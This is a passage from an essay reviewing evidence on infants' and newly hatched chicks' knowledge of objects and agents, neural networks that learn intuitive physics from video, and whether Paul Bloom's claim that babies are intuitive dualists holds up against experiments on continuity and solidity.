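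*I like the way you move*, a review, adds that a single dot can attract newborns' attention if it moves as an animate thing would. This would help a baby learn about agents by keeping her looking at them, but it does not show that she thinks a moving thing has a goal. The earliest good evidence that babies attribute goals is still the experiments with gloved hands at three months.

### Chicks that have seen almost nothing

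Chicks are better subjects than babies for this question. They can walk soon after hatching, so experimenters can watch where they go instead of relying on how long they look. Experimenters can also control everything a chick sees. And chicks imprint, meaning they treat a moving thing they see early in life as a companion and try to stay near it.

Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched chicks in darkness and showed them moving points of light as the first thing they ever saw. The chicks approached lights that moved like a walking hen. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* reports that the comparison displays were lights moving in arbitrary directions and a single frame of the hen moving rigidly. The preference can't have been learned, because the chicks had seen nothing before.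 But they also approached lights that moved like a walking cat, a potential predator. Vallortigara and colleagues think that the preference directs young animals towards anything that moves as vertebrates do, and that imprinting then teaches them the details. As with the newborns, this is a bias in attention, and calling it knowledge of agents would overstate it.

The evidence about objects is stronger. Regolin and Vallortigara reported in 1995 that young chicks, like human infants, perceive partly hidden objects as whole. Wood, Ullman and colleagues, including Spelke, studied completely hidden objects in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024). Eight chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first four days in chambers that displayed a virtual room, where a single object moved about with nothing to go behind. In the tests, two screens rose from the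 floor of the virtual room, and the object went behind one of them and stayed there for two minutes. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object and then slid to one side with the object still behind it, so the chick had to infer the object's location from the screen's movement.

Each chick completed more than 700 trials. In the first minute after the object disappeared, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the easier version, and seven of the eight did so in the harder one. By the second minute the preference was weak.

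A second experiment gave some chicks evidence against object permanence. Four chicks grew up in a natural world, where an object always came out from behind the screen it had gone behind. Four others grew up in an unnatural world, where it always came out from behind the other screen, as if it had teleported. The two rules were equally predictable, and each chick saw thousands of examples. When the object then stayed hidden, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen it had gone behind, even though those from the unnatural world could have learned to wait at the other one.

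The groups had only four chicks each, although every chick behaved the same way. A simpler explanation of the second experiment is that a chick goes to where it last saw its companion. The trials in which a screen moved the object are better evidence against this, but the experimenters did not use them with the chicks from the unnatural world. Experience does make some difference. In other studies, chicks that saw objects jump *visibly* from place to place later did badly on tests of object permanence. Chicks can apparently look for a hidden object without having seen things hide, as long as they have seen things move normally.

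Nobody can rear human babies in the dark to test whether they are like chicks in this respect, so the claim that they are depends on Spelke's argument from evolution. The argument is fairly persuasive for objects, because chicks and infants succeed at similar tasks. But a chick has to follow its mother almost at once, while a newborn baby can't move around by itself, so the two may not need the same abilities at the start of life.

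### Practice before birth

If chicks do not learn object permanence by watching things hide, something else must produce it. Before fetal mice can see, cells in their retinas produce patterns of activity that resemble the flow of images an animal sees as it walks, and these patterns travel to the superior colliculus. They may prepare the mouse to perceive depth, and could explain why Gibson's dark-reared rats perceived it too. By analogy, Spelke offers the guess that other activity beneath the cortex might simulate solid, continuous bodies that move and interact, and so prepare an infant for her first encounters with objects.

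In a more definite proposal, Wood and colleagues suggest that two things could together give a newborn a bias towards continuous objects. The first is the waves of activity that sweep across the retina before birth or hatching. Each wave is bounded, holds together and travels along a connected path, much as an object does. The second is that the brain strengthens connections between neurons that fire in close succession, which favours things that persist over time. If the bias forms in a critical period, after which learning slows or stops, that might also explain why the chicks ignored thousands of teleporting objects. The proposal fits cohesion and continuity well, but it is less clear how such waves could prepare a brain to expect that things move one another only by touching.

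Simulations offer some support. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers, a general type of neural network, on simulated retinal waves. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, as in the visual systems of newborn animals. Nobody tested these networks for object permanence. Two of the researchers also worked on the chick experiments, which they took as evidence of a core bias for objects. Yet here they side with empiricism, because the networks acquired their structure by adapting to input.

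This disagreement is largely about words. Retinal waves are not encounters with objects, so a system they shape is innate by Spelke's definition. A psychologist who counts every effect of stimulation as learning would say the animal learned it before birth. Spelke suspects that experience does shape the fetal brain, but that the brain generates the most important experiences itself. Vincent Reid, one of the commentators on her book, proposed that fetuses also learn from light that reaches the womb. She replied that rats and chicks kept in darkness before and after birth perceive the world at least as well as newborn babies do.

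### Too much built in, or too little?

Three of the 25 commentaries on Spelke's book said she credits infants with too much, and many more said she credits them with too little.

In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that Spelke assumes core knowledge is simply a product of evolution, and so never explains how it develops in an individual. Spelke replies mainly to their standard of proof, which treats all stimulation as potentially crucial until someone rules it out. She points out that no experiment can meet this standard, since a heartbeat is a source of stimulation and no animal can live without one. She also rejects their definition of learning as any functional change that results from experience, because a concussion from a fall can change how someone thinks without that person having learned anything.

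Spelke is right about the standard of proof, but the original complaint still holds. The chick experiments show which experiences are unnecessary but don't show what happens inside the egg. Her idea about spontaneous activity is only the beginning of an answer until someone finds the activity and shows that a chick deprived of it loses track of hidden objects.

Rational constructivists such as Fei Xu and Alison Gopnik think that children learn quickly by general methods similar to those of scientists. On this view, children may start with simple theories about the world, but they revise or replace them as evidence comes in, using the kind of probabilistic reasoning that Bayes' theorem describes. Cain explains that this weakens the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because evidence compatible with several hypotheses can still make one much more probable than the others. But constructivists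 have not yet said what the starting theories contain, or how a child comes up with the hypotheses she tests.

In their commentary, Liu and Xu argue that children can revise every core system. When researchers ask preschoolers about events like those in the infant experiments, the children express beliefs that conflict with core knowledge. Spelke replies, much as she did to the objection about faces, that only the beliefs change. That is possible, but it makes her claim harder to test, because she can attribute any change to beliefs. The unnatural world is better evidence for her side, because a learner who updates on evidence should have given up on continuity after thousands of contrary cases. Liu and Xu also think the object system is harder to revise than the agent system. If so, the half of Bloom's pair that deals with minds depends more on experience.

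Margolis and Laurence object from the opposite direction. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* (2024), they accept innate abstract representations in all six of Spelke's areas, but they think asking only how many core systems there are is too narrow. They think what matters is the "acquisition base", their term for all the unlearned psychological traits that make learning possible. This could include biases in attention, links between systems, a precise sense of one, two and three, and the idea that things might have been otherwise. Some of it might not be evident at birth, which would also fit Leslie's claim that theory of mind matures in the second year.

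Spelke keeps the list short because she thinks a child who started with a great many concepts would get lost among the possible combinations when trying to work out a new one. Margolis and Laurence reply that adults have far more concepts than infants and manage perfectly well. They add that a child with no notion of possibility could hardly see the point of learning the word "might". Spelke concedes that some representation of possibility may be innate, but suggests that it builds on the system for places. When a rat meets an unexpected barrier, it pauses while cells in its brain fire in sequences that match the different routes it could take. To explain how children find the right concept among so many possible ones, she again appeals to language, which narrows the search. Neither side has a way to count what is innate. This matters for Bloom because two systems look like a natural source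 of dualism partly when there are few others. If the mind starts out with dozens of specialized devices, a division into body and soul needs more explanation.

### Can a machine learn it?

Researchers can now test how much experience it takes to learn about objects by training a neural network that has no built-in notion of an object. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting the missing parts of videos. They showed it pairs of possible and impossible events and measured its "surprise", the gap between its predictions and what came next. On a benchmark called IntPhys, the main model picked out the impossible video 98 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. A version trained on 128 hours of video, replayed many times, still scored above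 70 per cent. The networks did well on object permanence and continuity, but on solidity and collisions they did not reliably beat untrained ones. Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge need not be hard-wired.

Later results are more mixed. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children, then tested it on *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder benchmark with more realistic scenes. It scored 50 per cent, compared with 96 for people, and a network trained on over a million hours of video scored only 52. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much better results from a different design trained on similar video, using 868 hours from children's head cameras, or 132 hours from one child.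 Their network came close to a perfect score on most short tests of cohesion, support and pushing, but the tests did not include hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined what V-JEPA 2, a newer version, predicts for the hidden part of a scene. In their main test it lost a moving object within about 0.3 seconds, although one version scored 84 per cent on the original IntPhys. Brief extra training on balls in boxes was enough to make it predict that a closed box keeps its contents. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that a score pooled over a whole scene may reflect something other than the impossible event, which is the same worry that critics of looking-time experiments have about babies.

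Even a network that passed every test would show only that the videos contain enough information to learn from, not that babies learn this way. The children's videos begin at five or six months, when infants already expect hidden objects to persist, and the chicks succeeded without having seen anything hide. A general learner would presumably have learned the rule of the unnatural world, but the chicks did not. The successful networks also start with some structure. Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism", because the design of their network, its learning method and the procedures for extracting objects from its predictions are all built in, while its knowledge of the world comes from experience. They see this as a challenge to nativists who think that infants start with many innate concepts, and it does weaken the claim that nobody could learn about objects from so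 little experience. None of these experiments tested whether a network could learn from video that people have goals, so they don't weaken the similar claim about agents.

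## How does Bloom get from two systems to dualism?

Bloom presented his argument in a book, *Descartes' Baby* (2004), and in his talk of the same year. He returned to it in *Is God an Accident?* (2005), an essay for *The Atlantic*. The argument has six steps:

1. Infants have a system for understanding bodies.
2. They have another system for understanding minds.
3. The two systems are distinct.
4. Both apply to people, so we think of a person in two ways, as a body and as a soul.
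5. It therefore seems obvious that bodies and souls are separate things. We feel that we occupy our bodies, not that we *are* our bodies.
6. A soul that is separate from its body could move to another body or go on without one, so people find it easy to believe in body swaps, spirits and life after death.

Bloom argues that the two systems are distinct, comparing them to two computers in a baby's brain that run separate programs. He says that infants come to understand people somewhat later than objects, and that our social understanding evolved more recently than our grasp of the physical world, which many species share. He also describes autistic children as having trouble understanding other minds but understanding material objects perfectly well, which suggests that an impairment can affect one system and spare the other.

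This is reasonable support for separate mechanisms. But people who cannot see colour can still see shape, and nobody concludes that an apple's colour and its shape are two separate things.

### From two ways of thinking to two things

Bloom concedes that having both systems does not make a child a dualist, and he calls the issue far from settled. For evidence that children do separate bodies from souls, he turns to what older children say about the brain and about a dead mouse. So the two systems might explain why people are dualists, but we cannot conclude that people are dualists just because they have both systems.

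Having two separate systems does not by itself lead people to believe in two separate things. The number system is distinct from the object system, and someone looking at a bowl of apples can think of them as solid things or as a group of about eight. She does not conclude that the number is a separate thing in the bowl, or that it will remain after she has eaten the apples. Some philosophers hold that numbers exist apart from the things we count, but they reach that view by argument. Sight and touch are also separate systems, yet we assume that the cup we see is the cup we feel.

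Spelke's distinction between an agent system and a social system complicates Bloom's argument. If each system gave rise to its own kind of entity, we would expect people to think of a person as a body, an agent and a companion. Some religious traditions divide a person into body, soul and spirit, but that division doesn't match this one.

The philosopher Talia Welsh made a related objection in a 2004 review of *Descartes' Baby*. She can see that a cat wants to go out without believing that it has a Cartesian mind, and infants who attribute intentions to people may be in the same position. To be born dualists, she argues, they would have to assume that mental states belong to a realm different in nature from the body. She would rather describe the infant findings as "primary inter-subjectivity".

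The last step of the argument is also weaker than it looks. Bloom's favourite stories, like Kafka's, are about people who change bodies. Homer's sailors become pigs, and a teenager in a film wakes up as a grown woman. Readers who follow these stories accept that a person can change bodies, but they need not accept that she could have no body at all. Shtulman (2022), in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science*, cites Mitch Hodge's observation that art and literature usually depict the souls of the dead as having bodies. In *Are humans intuitive dualists?*, Hodge argues against Bloom's conjecture that people are intuitive dualists of Descartes' kind.

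### The clash version

Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, defends a version of the argument meant to fill the gap. In *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males* (2023), she argues that the two systems produce conflicting accounts of the same event, such as a person reaching for a bottle of water.

1. A hand is solid and holds together, so the object system treats it as an object.
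2. Objects move only when something touches them.
3. The hand moves although nothing has touched it.
4. Theory of mind supplies a cause, which is that the person believes there is water in the bottle.
5. To remove the conflict, people assume that mental states are not physical, so the rule about contact does not apply to them.

Berent and Sansiveri (2025), in *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, credit the idea to Bloom, though his emphasis is different. In his 2004 talk, he says that the two ways of seeing a person "coexist pleasantly enough" most of the time, whereas Berent expects a small, unnoticed conflict every time someone reaches for a cup of coffee.

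The clash would explain why thinking about objects and minds leads to dualism while thinking about objects and numbers does not, since counting apples never breaks a rule about how apples behave. It also raises a testable question about how people imagine minds. Berent and Sansiveri distinguish two possibilities. People may think only that minds are not physical, or they may go further and think of minds as the opposite of bodies, as something airy.

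Berent and Sansiveri cite brain-imaging studies as evidence that both systems respond when we watch someone act. Human bodies and inanimate objects engage a common network in the frontal and parietal lobes, and watching people act also engages regions linked to mindreading. When either the physical or the mindreading system is more active, the other tends to be less active. Berent and Sansiveri take this as a sign that the systems clash. It could just as well mean that they compete for attention, as Spelke thinks the object and number systems do. Such competition would give people no reason to think that minds are immaterial.

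The earlier steps have problems too. A hand is attached to an arm, so something is touching it when it moves, and the puzzle arises only when we ask what made the whole body move. If, as Spelke thinks, the object system does not apply to things that move by themselves, it makes no prediction about a person who stands up and walks, so it does not conflict with theory of mind in that case.

Even if there is a conflict, people could resolve it more easily than by adopting dualism. Someone who notices that a body has moved without an outside push could suppose that something physical inside the body moved it.

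### Boxes that start by themselves

By seven months, infants seem to expect an object to need a push before it moves, but not to expect this of a person. Amanda Woodward and her colleagues showed seven-month-olds videos much like William Ball's display of a hidden collision, but with large pillars on wheels. With the screen gone, infants again looked longer when the first pillar stopped short and the second moved anyway than when the first hit the second. When a man and a woman took the place of the pillars, infants looked about equally at both events.

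Infants have plenty of experience with people, and people look very different from pillars, so Yuyan Luo led experiments that used the same object in both conditions. Baillargeon, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2009) describe them in *The Origins of Object Knowledge*. In one, five-month-olds watched a small box covered in red felt slide behind a screen and come back. Half of the infants saw a gloved hand hit the box to start it, and the others saw the box start by itself. The experimenters then took the screen away, and the box turned back either when it hit a wall or in open space. Infants who had seen the hand start the box looked longer when it turned back in open space. Those who had seen it start by itself looked about equally at both events.

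The reaction of the infants who had seen the hand also suggests that babies expect objects to move along a smooth path at a younger age than Spelke's group had found. Baillargeon and her colleagues attribute the difference to the display in that earlier work, in which the ball ended up only slightly out of place.

Infants did not think a self-moving box could do just anything. They looked longer when it appeared to go through a solid block than when it went under a table. Six-month-olds looked longer when a self-moving box vanished from behind a single screen than when a second screen stood beside the first, as if they thought it might have slipped behind the second. When the box had given no sign of moving by itself, they looked equally long in both cases. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* reports that the same team also found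 that infants were not surprised if a self-moving box stayed put when something hit it, or hung in midair when a hand let go of it.

Baillargeon and her colleagues conclude that infants credit self-moving things with an internal source of energy. If infants think of people in this way, a woman who reaches for a bottle is no more mysterious to them than the box. The source of her movement is inside a solid body that cannot pass through walls, and it need not be immaterial. "Internal energy" may go beyond the data, since infants might just stop applying the rule about contact to anything they have seen start moving by itself, but that would prevent a clash between the two systems equally well.

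Some evidence suggests that children expect to find something physical inside things that move by themselves. Infants of eight to ten months looked longer when a furry object that moved by itself turned out to be hollow. Kominsky, Shafto and Bonawitz (2021), in *There's something inside*, showed 92 four-year-olds two puppets, one that moved by itself and one that a person pushed and pulled. The children then chose among "X-rays" showing clockwork, biological tissue or nothing. Twenty chose the empty X-ray for the self-moving puppet and 31 for the other. They had no clear preference between clockwork and tissue, although they did better than chance at matching tissue to a sheep and clockwork to a motorcycle. The difference between the puppets was barely significant (p = 0.046), and two-thirds of the children thought that even the puppet that needed pushing had something inside. Still, the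 children showed no sign of thinking that a thing that moves by itself must have a cause outside the physical world.

Berent could reply that energy does not explain why the hand goes towards the *water*. A clockwork mouse moves by itself, but not because it is thirsty. Several studies suggest that infants separate self-movement from goals, since they attributed goals to things that had not started moving by themselves, or failed to attribute goals to things that had. Kominsky (2022), in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, lists other features by which very young infants recognize agents, such as eyes, faces and body covering. So we probably do need the idea of a mind to explain what people do. But it does not follow that we need the idea of an *immaterial* mind, because a desire could be one more thing inside the body.

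### Other ways to become a dualist

The most obvious alternative is that children learn dualism from the people around them. Shtulman thinks that separating minds from bodies is counterintuitive and depends on particular religious traditions. In his view, we ordinarily learn about other minds by looking at bodies. We look at how someone's limbs move to see where she is heading, and at her posture to see whether she is relaxed. If he is right, children start with the idea of a person who has a body, and a culture that believes in bodiless souls has to teach them to think of a person without one.

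Berent objects that learning alone cannot explain why dualism is so common across cultures. The objection has some force, since unconnected societies would otherwise have to invent souls separately and for no shared reason. But it depends on dualism being common everywhere, which Shtulman disputes. The possessive language that Bloom mentions is unlikely to be the cause, because we also talk about "my mind" and "my soul", and nobody concludes from this that she is something other than her mind.

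Universal experiences could explain a widespread belief without any innate basis. Bloom himself mentions two. People sometimes seem to leave their bodies in dreams, and their bodies sometimes disobey them. Saint Augustine's examples of disobedience were impotence and unwanted arousal, and Bloom's is a baby who howls with frustration while learning to crawl. Dreams fit dualism, but they are less help than they seem, because a dreamer has to interpret them before they can lead her to it. She usually has a body in the dream. When she wakes and learns that her body never left the bed, she might conclude that some other part of her travelled, or that nothing did.

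In *The Cognitive Psychology of Belief in the Supernatural*, an article for *American Scientist*, the psychologist Jesse Bering asks whether belief in God and an afterlife might be the natural, default state of the human mind. He starts from death, arguing that nobody can imagine having no mental states. We know what it is like not to be hungry or to see nothing, but we have never experienced an absence of all thought and feeling, so any attempt to imagine being dead includes a conscious observer. We therefore go on attributing thoughts and wishes to the dead.

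Bering's proposal doesn't require separate systems for bodies and minds, and it explains why someone who is sure that death is the end might still wonder whether a dead friend knows he is dead. However, it doesn't explain much beyond death. Readers who accept that Kafka's insect is a man, for example, are not trying to imagine having no experience. We can also easily say that someone under a general anaesthetic is thinking nothing, though we can't imagine that from the inside either.

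Fiala, Arico and Nichols, in *On the Psychological Origins of Dualism*, trace the intuition to the way we attribute consciousness. They propose two processes, a quick, automatic one that responds to cues such as eyes or lifelike movement, and a slow, deliberate one. A neuroscientist's description of a brain has none of the cues that trigger the quick process, so even someone who has reasoned her way to materialism feels that the description leaves out the experience. This would explain why people are surprised to learn that a brain region is "involved" in love or politics. The proposal explains why brains seem the wrong sort of thing to be conscious more than it explains why souls seem able to travel. Mazor (2025), in *Mind-body dualism as social signaling*, looks instead to the social role of our intuitions that we are more than our bodies and act freely.

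Several of these explanations could be true together. If Bloom or Berent is right about infants, stories about souls may spread because listeners already find them easy to believe. If Shtulman is right, people's dualism comes mostly from the stories.

### What each account leads us to expect

| Explanation of dualism | Infants | Children | Across cultures | People with weaker theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
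| Two separate systems (Bloom) | Do not think of people as physical objects, in his boldest version | Separate mind from body without teaching, and more than adults do | Dualism everywhere, with local details about the afterlife | Weaker dualism |
| A clash between the systems (Berent) | Apply the rules for objects to human bodies | Become dualists as they learn to explain actions by mental states | Dualism everywhere | Weaker dualism |
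| Learning from culture | No dualism | Start without it and acquire it from stories and religion | Varies with local beliefs | No direct effect |
| Dreams and disobedient bodies | No dualism | Become dualists as they start to reflect on these experiences | Widespread, because everyone dreams | No direct effect |
| Failure to imagine having no mental states (Bering) | No dualism | Expect thoughts and wishes to outlast death more than sight or hunger | The same pattern everywhere, even where people reject an afterlife | Hard to say |

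Studies of people with weaker theory of mind can't distinguish Bloom's account from Berent's, because Bloom and Berent expect the same result. These studies don't rule out the learning account either, since a child who is good at working out what others think may also take in stories about souls more easily.

The age at which children become dualists is more informative. Shtulman suggests looking at how they imagine gods. If dualism is intuitive, children should first think of a god as a mind without a body, and give it a body only if their religion does. If they have to learn dualism, they should first imagine a god who eats and sits down, and some of them should later stop thinking of it as having a body.

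Berent warns against reading such results too simply. In *How to tell a dualist?*, a summary of her work for the Cognitive Science Society, she compares dualism to a taste for cheap coffee. Two people may both want coffee that is cheap and tastes good but go to different cafés because they rank the two wishes differently. She argues that dualism competes in the same way with essentialism, the belief that living things have an innate essence in their bodies. A person who imagines a hungry ghost may still be a dualist whose essentialism outweighed their dualism in that case.

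She may be right, but this makes the theory harder to refute, since essentialism can account for almost any sign that people picture souls with bodies. She responds by comparing two questions. If people think of thoughts as separate from the body, they should doubt that a perfect copy of someone's body would have that person's thoughts, but they should not be as doubtful that the thoughts survive the person's death. A general tendency to say yes or no could not produce that combination.

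Bloom's account differs most clearly from Berent's on infants. In his talk, Bloom suggests that babies are "super-dualists", who see people as entirely immaterial and therefore not subject to solidity or gravity. Such a baby would feel no clash when a hand moved by itself, because she would not see the hand as an object. Berent's account requires babies, or at least older children, to see that a hand is as solid as a ball. Liu and Spelke count solidity among the assumptions that infants use to make sense of what agents do.

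## Do infants treat people as solid bodies?

If babies are super-dualists, as Bloom suggests, they should not be surprised when a person does something no solid body can do. Two groups of researchers have tested this with five-month-olds and reached opposite conclusions. One group showed the infants a person who seemed to jump from place to place, and the other showed them a hand that seemed to pass through a wall.

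### People need no push

The question goes back to the experiment with large pillars on wheels, which Woodward, Phillips and Spelke (1993) reported in *Infants' Expectations about the Motion of Animate versus Inanimate Objects*. They showed the pillars to 16 seven-month-olds, and a man and a woman in place of the pillars to another 16. Infants looked for a total of 57.7 seconds when one pillar stopped about 30 centimetres short of the other and the other moved anyway, and for 48.2 seconds when the two collided. With people, they looked for 40.3 seconds when there was no contact and 49.1 seconds when there was a collision. The two groups of infants differed reliably, though only on a one-tailed test (p < 0.05).

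Woodward and colleagues suggest that infants may expect people to avoid bumping into each other. Infants may also simply have liked watching the collision, in which the actors slammed into each other with as much of their bodies as possible. Either way, they did not find it odd that one person could set another in motion from a distance. Spelke, Phillips and Woodward reported the experiment again in a 1995 book chapter. Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007), in *Knowing who dunnit*, list other studies in which infants expected an inert object to move when and only when something hit it, but did not expect this of a person or anything else that could move by itself.

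Infants are right to exempt people from the contact principle, and as with the self-moving boxes, the exemption gives us no reason to think that they see people as immaterial. Woodward and colleagues left two possibilities open. Infants might at first keep the rules for people and objects separate, and so fail to realize that people must also move continuously and cannot pass through things. Or they might understand from the beginning that a person is both animate and physical.

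### A person behind two screens

Eleven years later, in *Do 5-month-old infants see humans as material objects?*, Kuhlmeier, Bloom and Wynn (2004) tried to decide between these possibilities. They adapted the two-screen experiment. In that experiment, infants looked longer at one object than at two if nothing had crossed the gap between the screens, which suggests that they expected two. Infants who had seen an object cross the gap looked longer at two.

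Kuhlmeier and her colleagues showed some five-month-olds a moving box and others a video of a person walking. The box or person moved either continuously or discontinuously across a gap, with ten infants in each condition. The infants then saw one or two boxes, or one or two people. How long they looked at the boxes depended on the movement they had seen, and the researchers concluded that infants apply the continuity principle to boxes. Infants who had watched a person walking looked equally long at one person and at two, whichever movement they had seen.

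Kuhlmeier and colleagues took this to mean that infants of this age are mistaken about people and "do not readily view humans as material objects". They saw it as the counterpart of the finding that infants interpret a hand's reach, but not a rod's, as aimed at a goal. Children might learn only later that their ways of interpreting people and objects overlap, and that people are in some respects just objects. The researchers left open whether infants were distinguishing humans from everything else, animate from inanimate things, or things with intentions from things without them.

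Bloom's super-dualist claim, made in a talk the same year, extends to solidity and gravity, which the experiment had not tested. He acknowledged that the claim was "somewhat controversial" and said that an exchange about it would appear in the journal *Cognition*.

### The trouble with a result of no difference

Infants might look equally long at one person and two because they think people can jump across gaps, or because they were watching something other than the path. Ten infants may also be too few to reveal a difference. Kuhlmeier and her colleagues warned that a null result calls for caution. Rakison and Cicchino (2004) argued in *Is an infant a people person?*, a critique published in *Cognition*, that this null result could not support the conclusion that infants think people can jump across gaps.

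They also questioned the result for boxes. Nine of the ten infants followed the expected pattern after a continuous movement, but the split was only six to four after a discontinuous one. If infants had looked longer at one display or the other at random, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about one time in fifty, and one at least as uneven as six to four about three times in four. So almost all the evidence that these infants applied continuity even to boxes comes from those who had seen a box move normally. Infants who had seen a box apparently jump the gap showed no clear sign of noticing. This matters because the claim about people depends on a contrast with boxes.

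Rakison and Cicchino offered a different explanation for why infants responded differently to the people. A walking person's arms and legs swing while the whole body moves across the screen, and infants as old as ten months have trouble following small movements and an overall path at the same time. Infants who watched the limbs may have missed the path. Kuhlmeier and her colleagues had checked that infants did not find the people more interesting than the boxes, but they had not established which part of the scene the infants were watching. Rakison and Cicchino predicted that a robot with moving parts would produce the same result as a person. A super-dualist baby should treat a robot as an object, unless its movements led her to take it for an agent, so testing this prediction would be a fairly direct way to compare the two explanations.

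The boxes also moved by themselves, which inanimate things do not normally do. Other studies had found that infants of six and seven months expect only people to start moving unaided. Rakison and Cicchino could not see why infants would accept that both people and boxes can do this, yet apply continuity to them differently. Rakison and Cicchino think infants learn about people and objects by general association. Infants come to link social actions only with people, but they link solidity and gravity with both, because everything they see confirms that both obey physical laws. On this account, infants never have a reason to exempt people from those laws.

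### An arm through a wall

Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2006), in *Five-month-old infants know humans are solid, like inanimate objects*, thought solidity would be a better test than continuity. Infants often see a person leave by one door and come back through another, which might look like a jump, but they have never seen anyone pass through a solid object. If Bloom is right, infants should not expect a wall to stop a person.

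The experiment included 34 five-month-olds. Sixteen watched a live human hand and 18 watched a toy train:

1. Before the experiment, each infant saw and touched two wooden walls, one long and green, the other short and orange.
2. The hand or train then appeared at the left of a small stage, slid along a white track, passed behind a panel in the middle and stopped on the far side. The infant watched this until she lost interest or had seen it 12 times.
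3. For the test, the experimenters put one of the walls in the middle of the stage, with its top showing above the panel. The short wall ended before the track. The long wall went right across it.
4. The hand or train made the same journey as before. With the short wall in place, it could have passed in front. With the long wall, it seemed to go straight through.

The hand entered with its palm towards the baby and its thumb up, and the arm or the rest of the train always extended off the left side of the stage. The experimenters began timing only when the front end emerged on the far side, so the infants were mostly looking at a motionless arm or train that appeared to have a wall running through it.

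The infants looked longer at the impossible event in both conditions, which makes a contrast with the result for contact:

| Principle | What moved | Looking at the event that breaks the rule for objects | Looking at the ordinary event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact (seven months, total of three trials) | Pillars | 57.7 s | 48.2 s |
| Contact (seven months, total of three trials) | People | 40.3 s | 49.1 s |
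| Solidity (five months, average) | Toy train | 12.3 s | 8.7 s |
| Solidity (five months, average) | Human hand | 11.7 s | 8.5 s |

Thirteen of the 16 infants who watched the hand looked longer when it seemed to go through the wall (p < 0.03 on a one-tailed test), as did 12 of the 18 who watched the train. Saxe and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between the hand and the train (p > 0.85).

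This last comparison is also a null result, so it calls for the same caution as the 2004 experiment. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two effects runs from about −4.2 to 5.0 seconds, and the effect itself was only about 3.4 seconds. The experiment therefore can't establish that infants are *as* surprised by a hand in a wall as by a train in a wall. But evidence against Bloom's claim doesn't depend on that, because the claim implies that the hand should cause no surprise at all. The evidence against it comes from the infants who watched the hand.

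A more serious worry is that the impossible event always involved a long green wall and the possible event always involved a short orange one, so infants may have preferred the look of one scene. Saxe and her colleagues showed the two walls alone to seven other infants, who looked at them for about the same time (3.2 and 3.4 seconds). But that is a small sample, and infants might still find a long wall more interesting when something appears on both sides of it.

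### Could both results be right?

We can imagine someone violating continuity or solidity without violating both. A ghost that drifts through a wall follows a connected path but occupies the same space as the bricks. Someone who vanishes from one room and reappears in the next violates continuity without being inside the wall. So infants might think that people cannot pass through things but can jump from place to place.

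Saxe and colleagues consider this unlikely. They argue that infants who thought people could jump could have supposed that the hand jumped to the far side of the wall, and would not have been surprised. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the arm still stretched back across the stage when the hand came to rest. A hand that had jumped past the wall would have left a gap in its own arm. Infants who think people can jump might still expect a person to stay in one piece, so the arm could have surprised them.

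Saxe and her colleagues prefer the explanation that infants think people can take unseen routes. The infants in the 2004 experiment could have thought that the person who disappeared behind one screen and came out from behind another had gone round the back, whereas the hand had no way round the wall. Baillargeon's group found that six-month-olds also seemed to think a self-moving box could move unseen from behind one screen to behind another. If infants think this about a box, thinking it about people has little to do with believing in souls.

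A hidden detour explains why infants were not surprised to see one person after a person had apparently jumped the gap, but not why they were not surprised to see two people after watching one walk across it in full view. Infants who saw boxes had responded most clearly in that second condition. Bloom's reading explains both results, because an infant who does not apply continuity to people cannot tell whether the person who comes out is the one who went in, and so has no reason to expect one person or two. Rakison and Cicchino's explanation also covers both, since infants who were watching the walker's limbs would not have noticed the path in either condition. With ten infants in each condition, chance could produce the same pattern.

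The 2004 videos also showed a whole person, while the later experiment showed only a hand and arm, so perhaps infants treat a person as a mind and a hand as an object. Saxe and her colleagues answer that much of the evidence that infants attribute goals to people also comes from experiments showing only hands and arms. That is a good reply, but the hands in those experiments reached for toys. The hand in the later experiment slid along a track and stopped, much as the train did, with no apparent purpose. Infants may have treated it as an object because nothing it did marked it as part of an agent. An experimenter could check this by having the hand reach for a toy on the far side of the wall.

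### Barriers, and what remains of the claim

The experiments on efficient reaching partly fill this gap. In the experiments with gloved hands, three-month-olds looked longer at a needlessly curved reach only if a barrier had previously been in the way. If they had thought a hand could pass through the barrier, the curved reach would have been just as needless with the barrier there, and removing it should have made no difference. Those infants were watching a hand with a goal, and they were two months younger than the infants in the dispute about continuity. Even on the more cautious interpretation, that infants only track what affects the path of an action, they knew that a solid barrier affects the path of a hand.

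Spelke now treats it as settled that infants see people as solid. In her *Précis*, which first appeared online in 2023, she writes that agents' movements are physically constrained, just as objects' are: "Agents cannot pass through walls or teleport." She cites no experiment for this sentence. The evidence for the claim about walls is reasonably good, but the only experiment described here that bears directly on teleporting people, from 2004, suggests the opposite.

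Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of that experiment in the 22 years since. It would be worth repeating with many more infants, with a robot as well as a person, and with a layout that rules out a detour. The result is a single null finding from small groups, with an uncertain comparison condition, and most later findings about infants and barriers make Bloom's interpretation less likely. The claim that babies see people as entirely immaterial has very little support. Barlev and Shtulman (2021), in *Minds, bodies, spirits, and gods*, also question the more general idea behind it, that infants apply only their understanding of minds to people, not their understanding of physical things.

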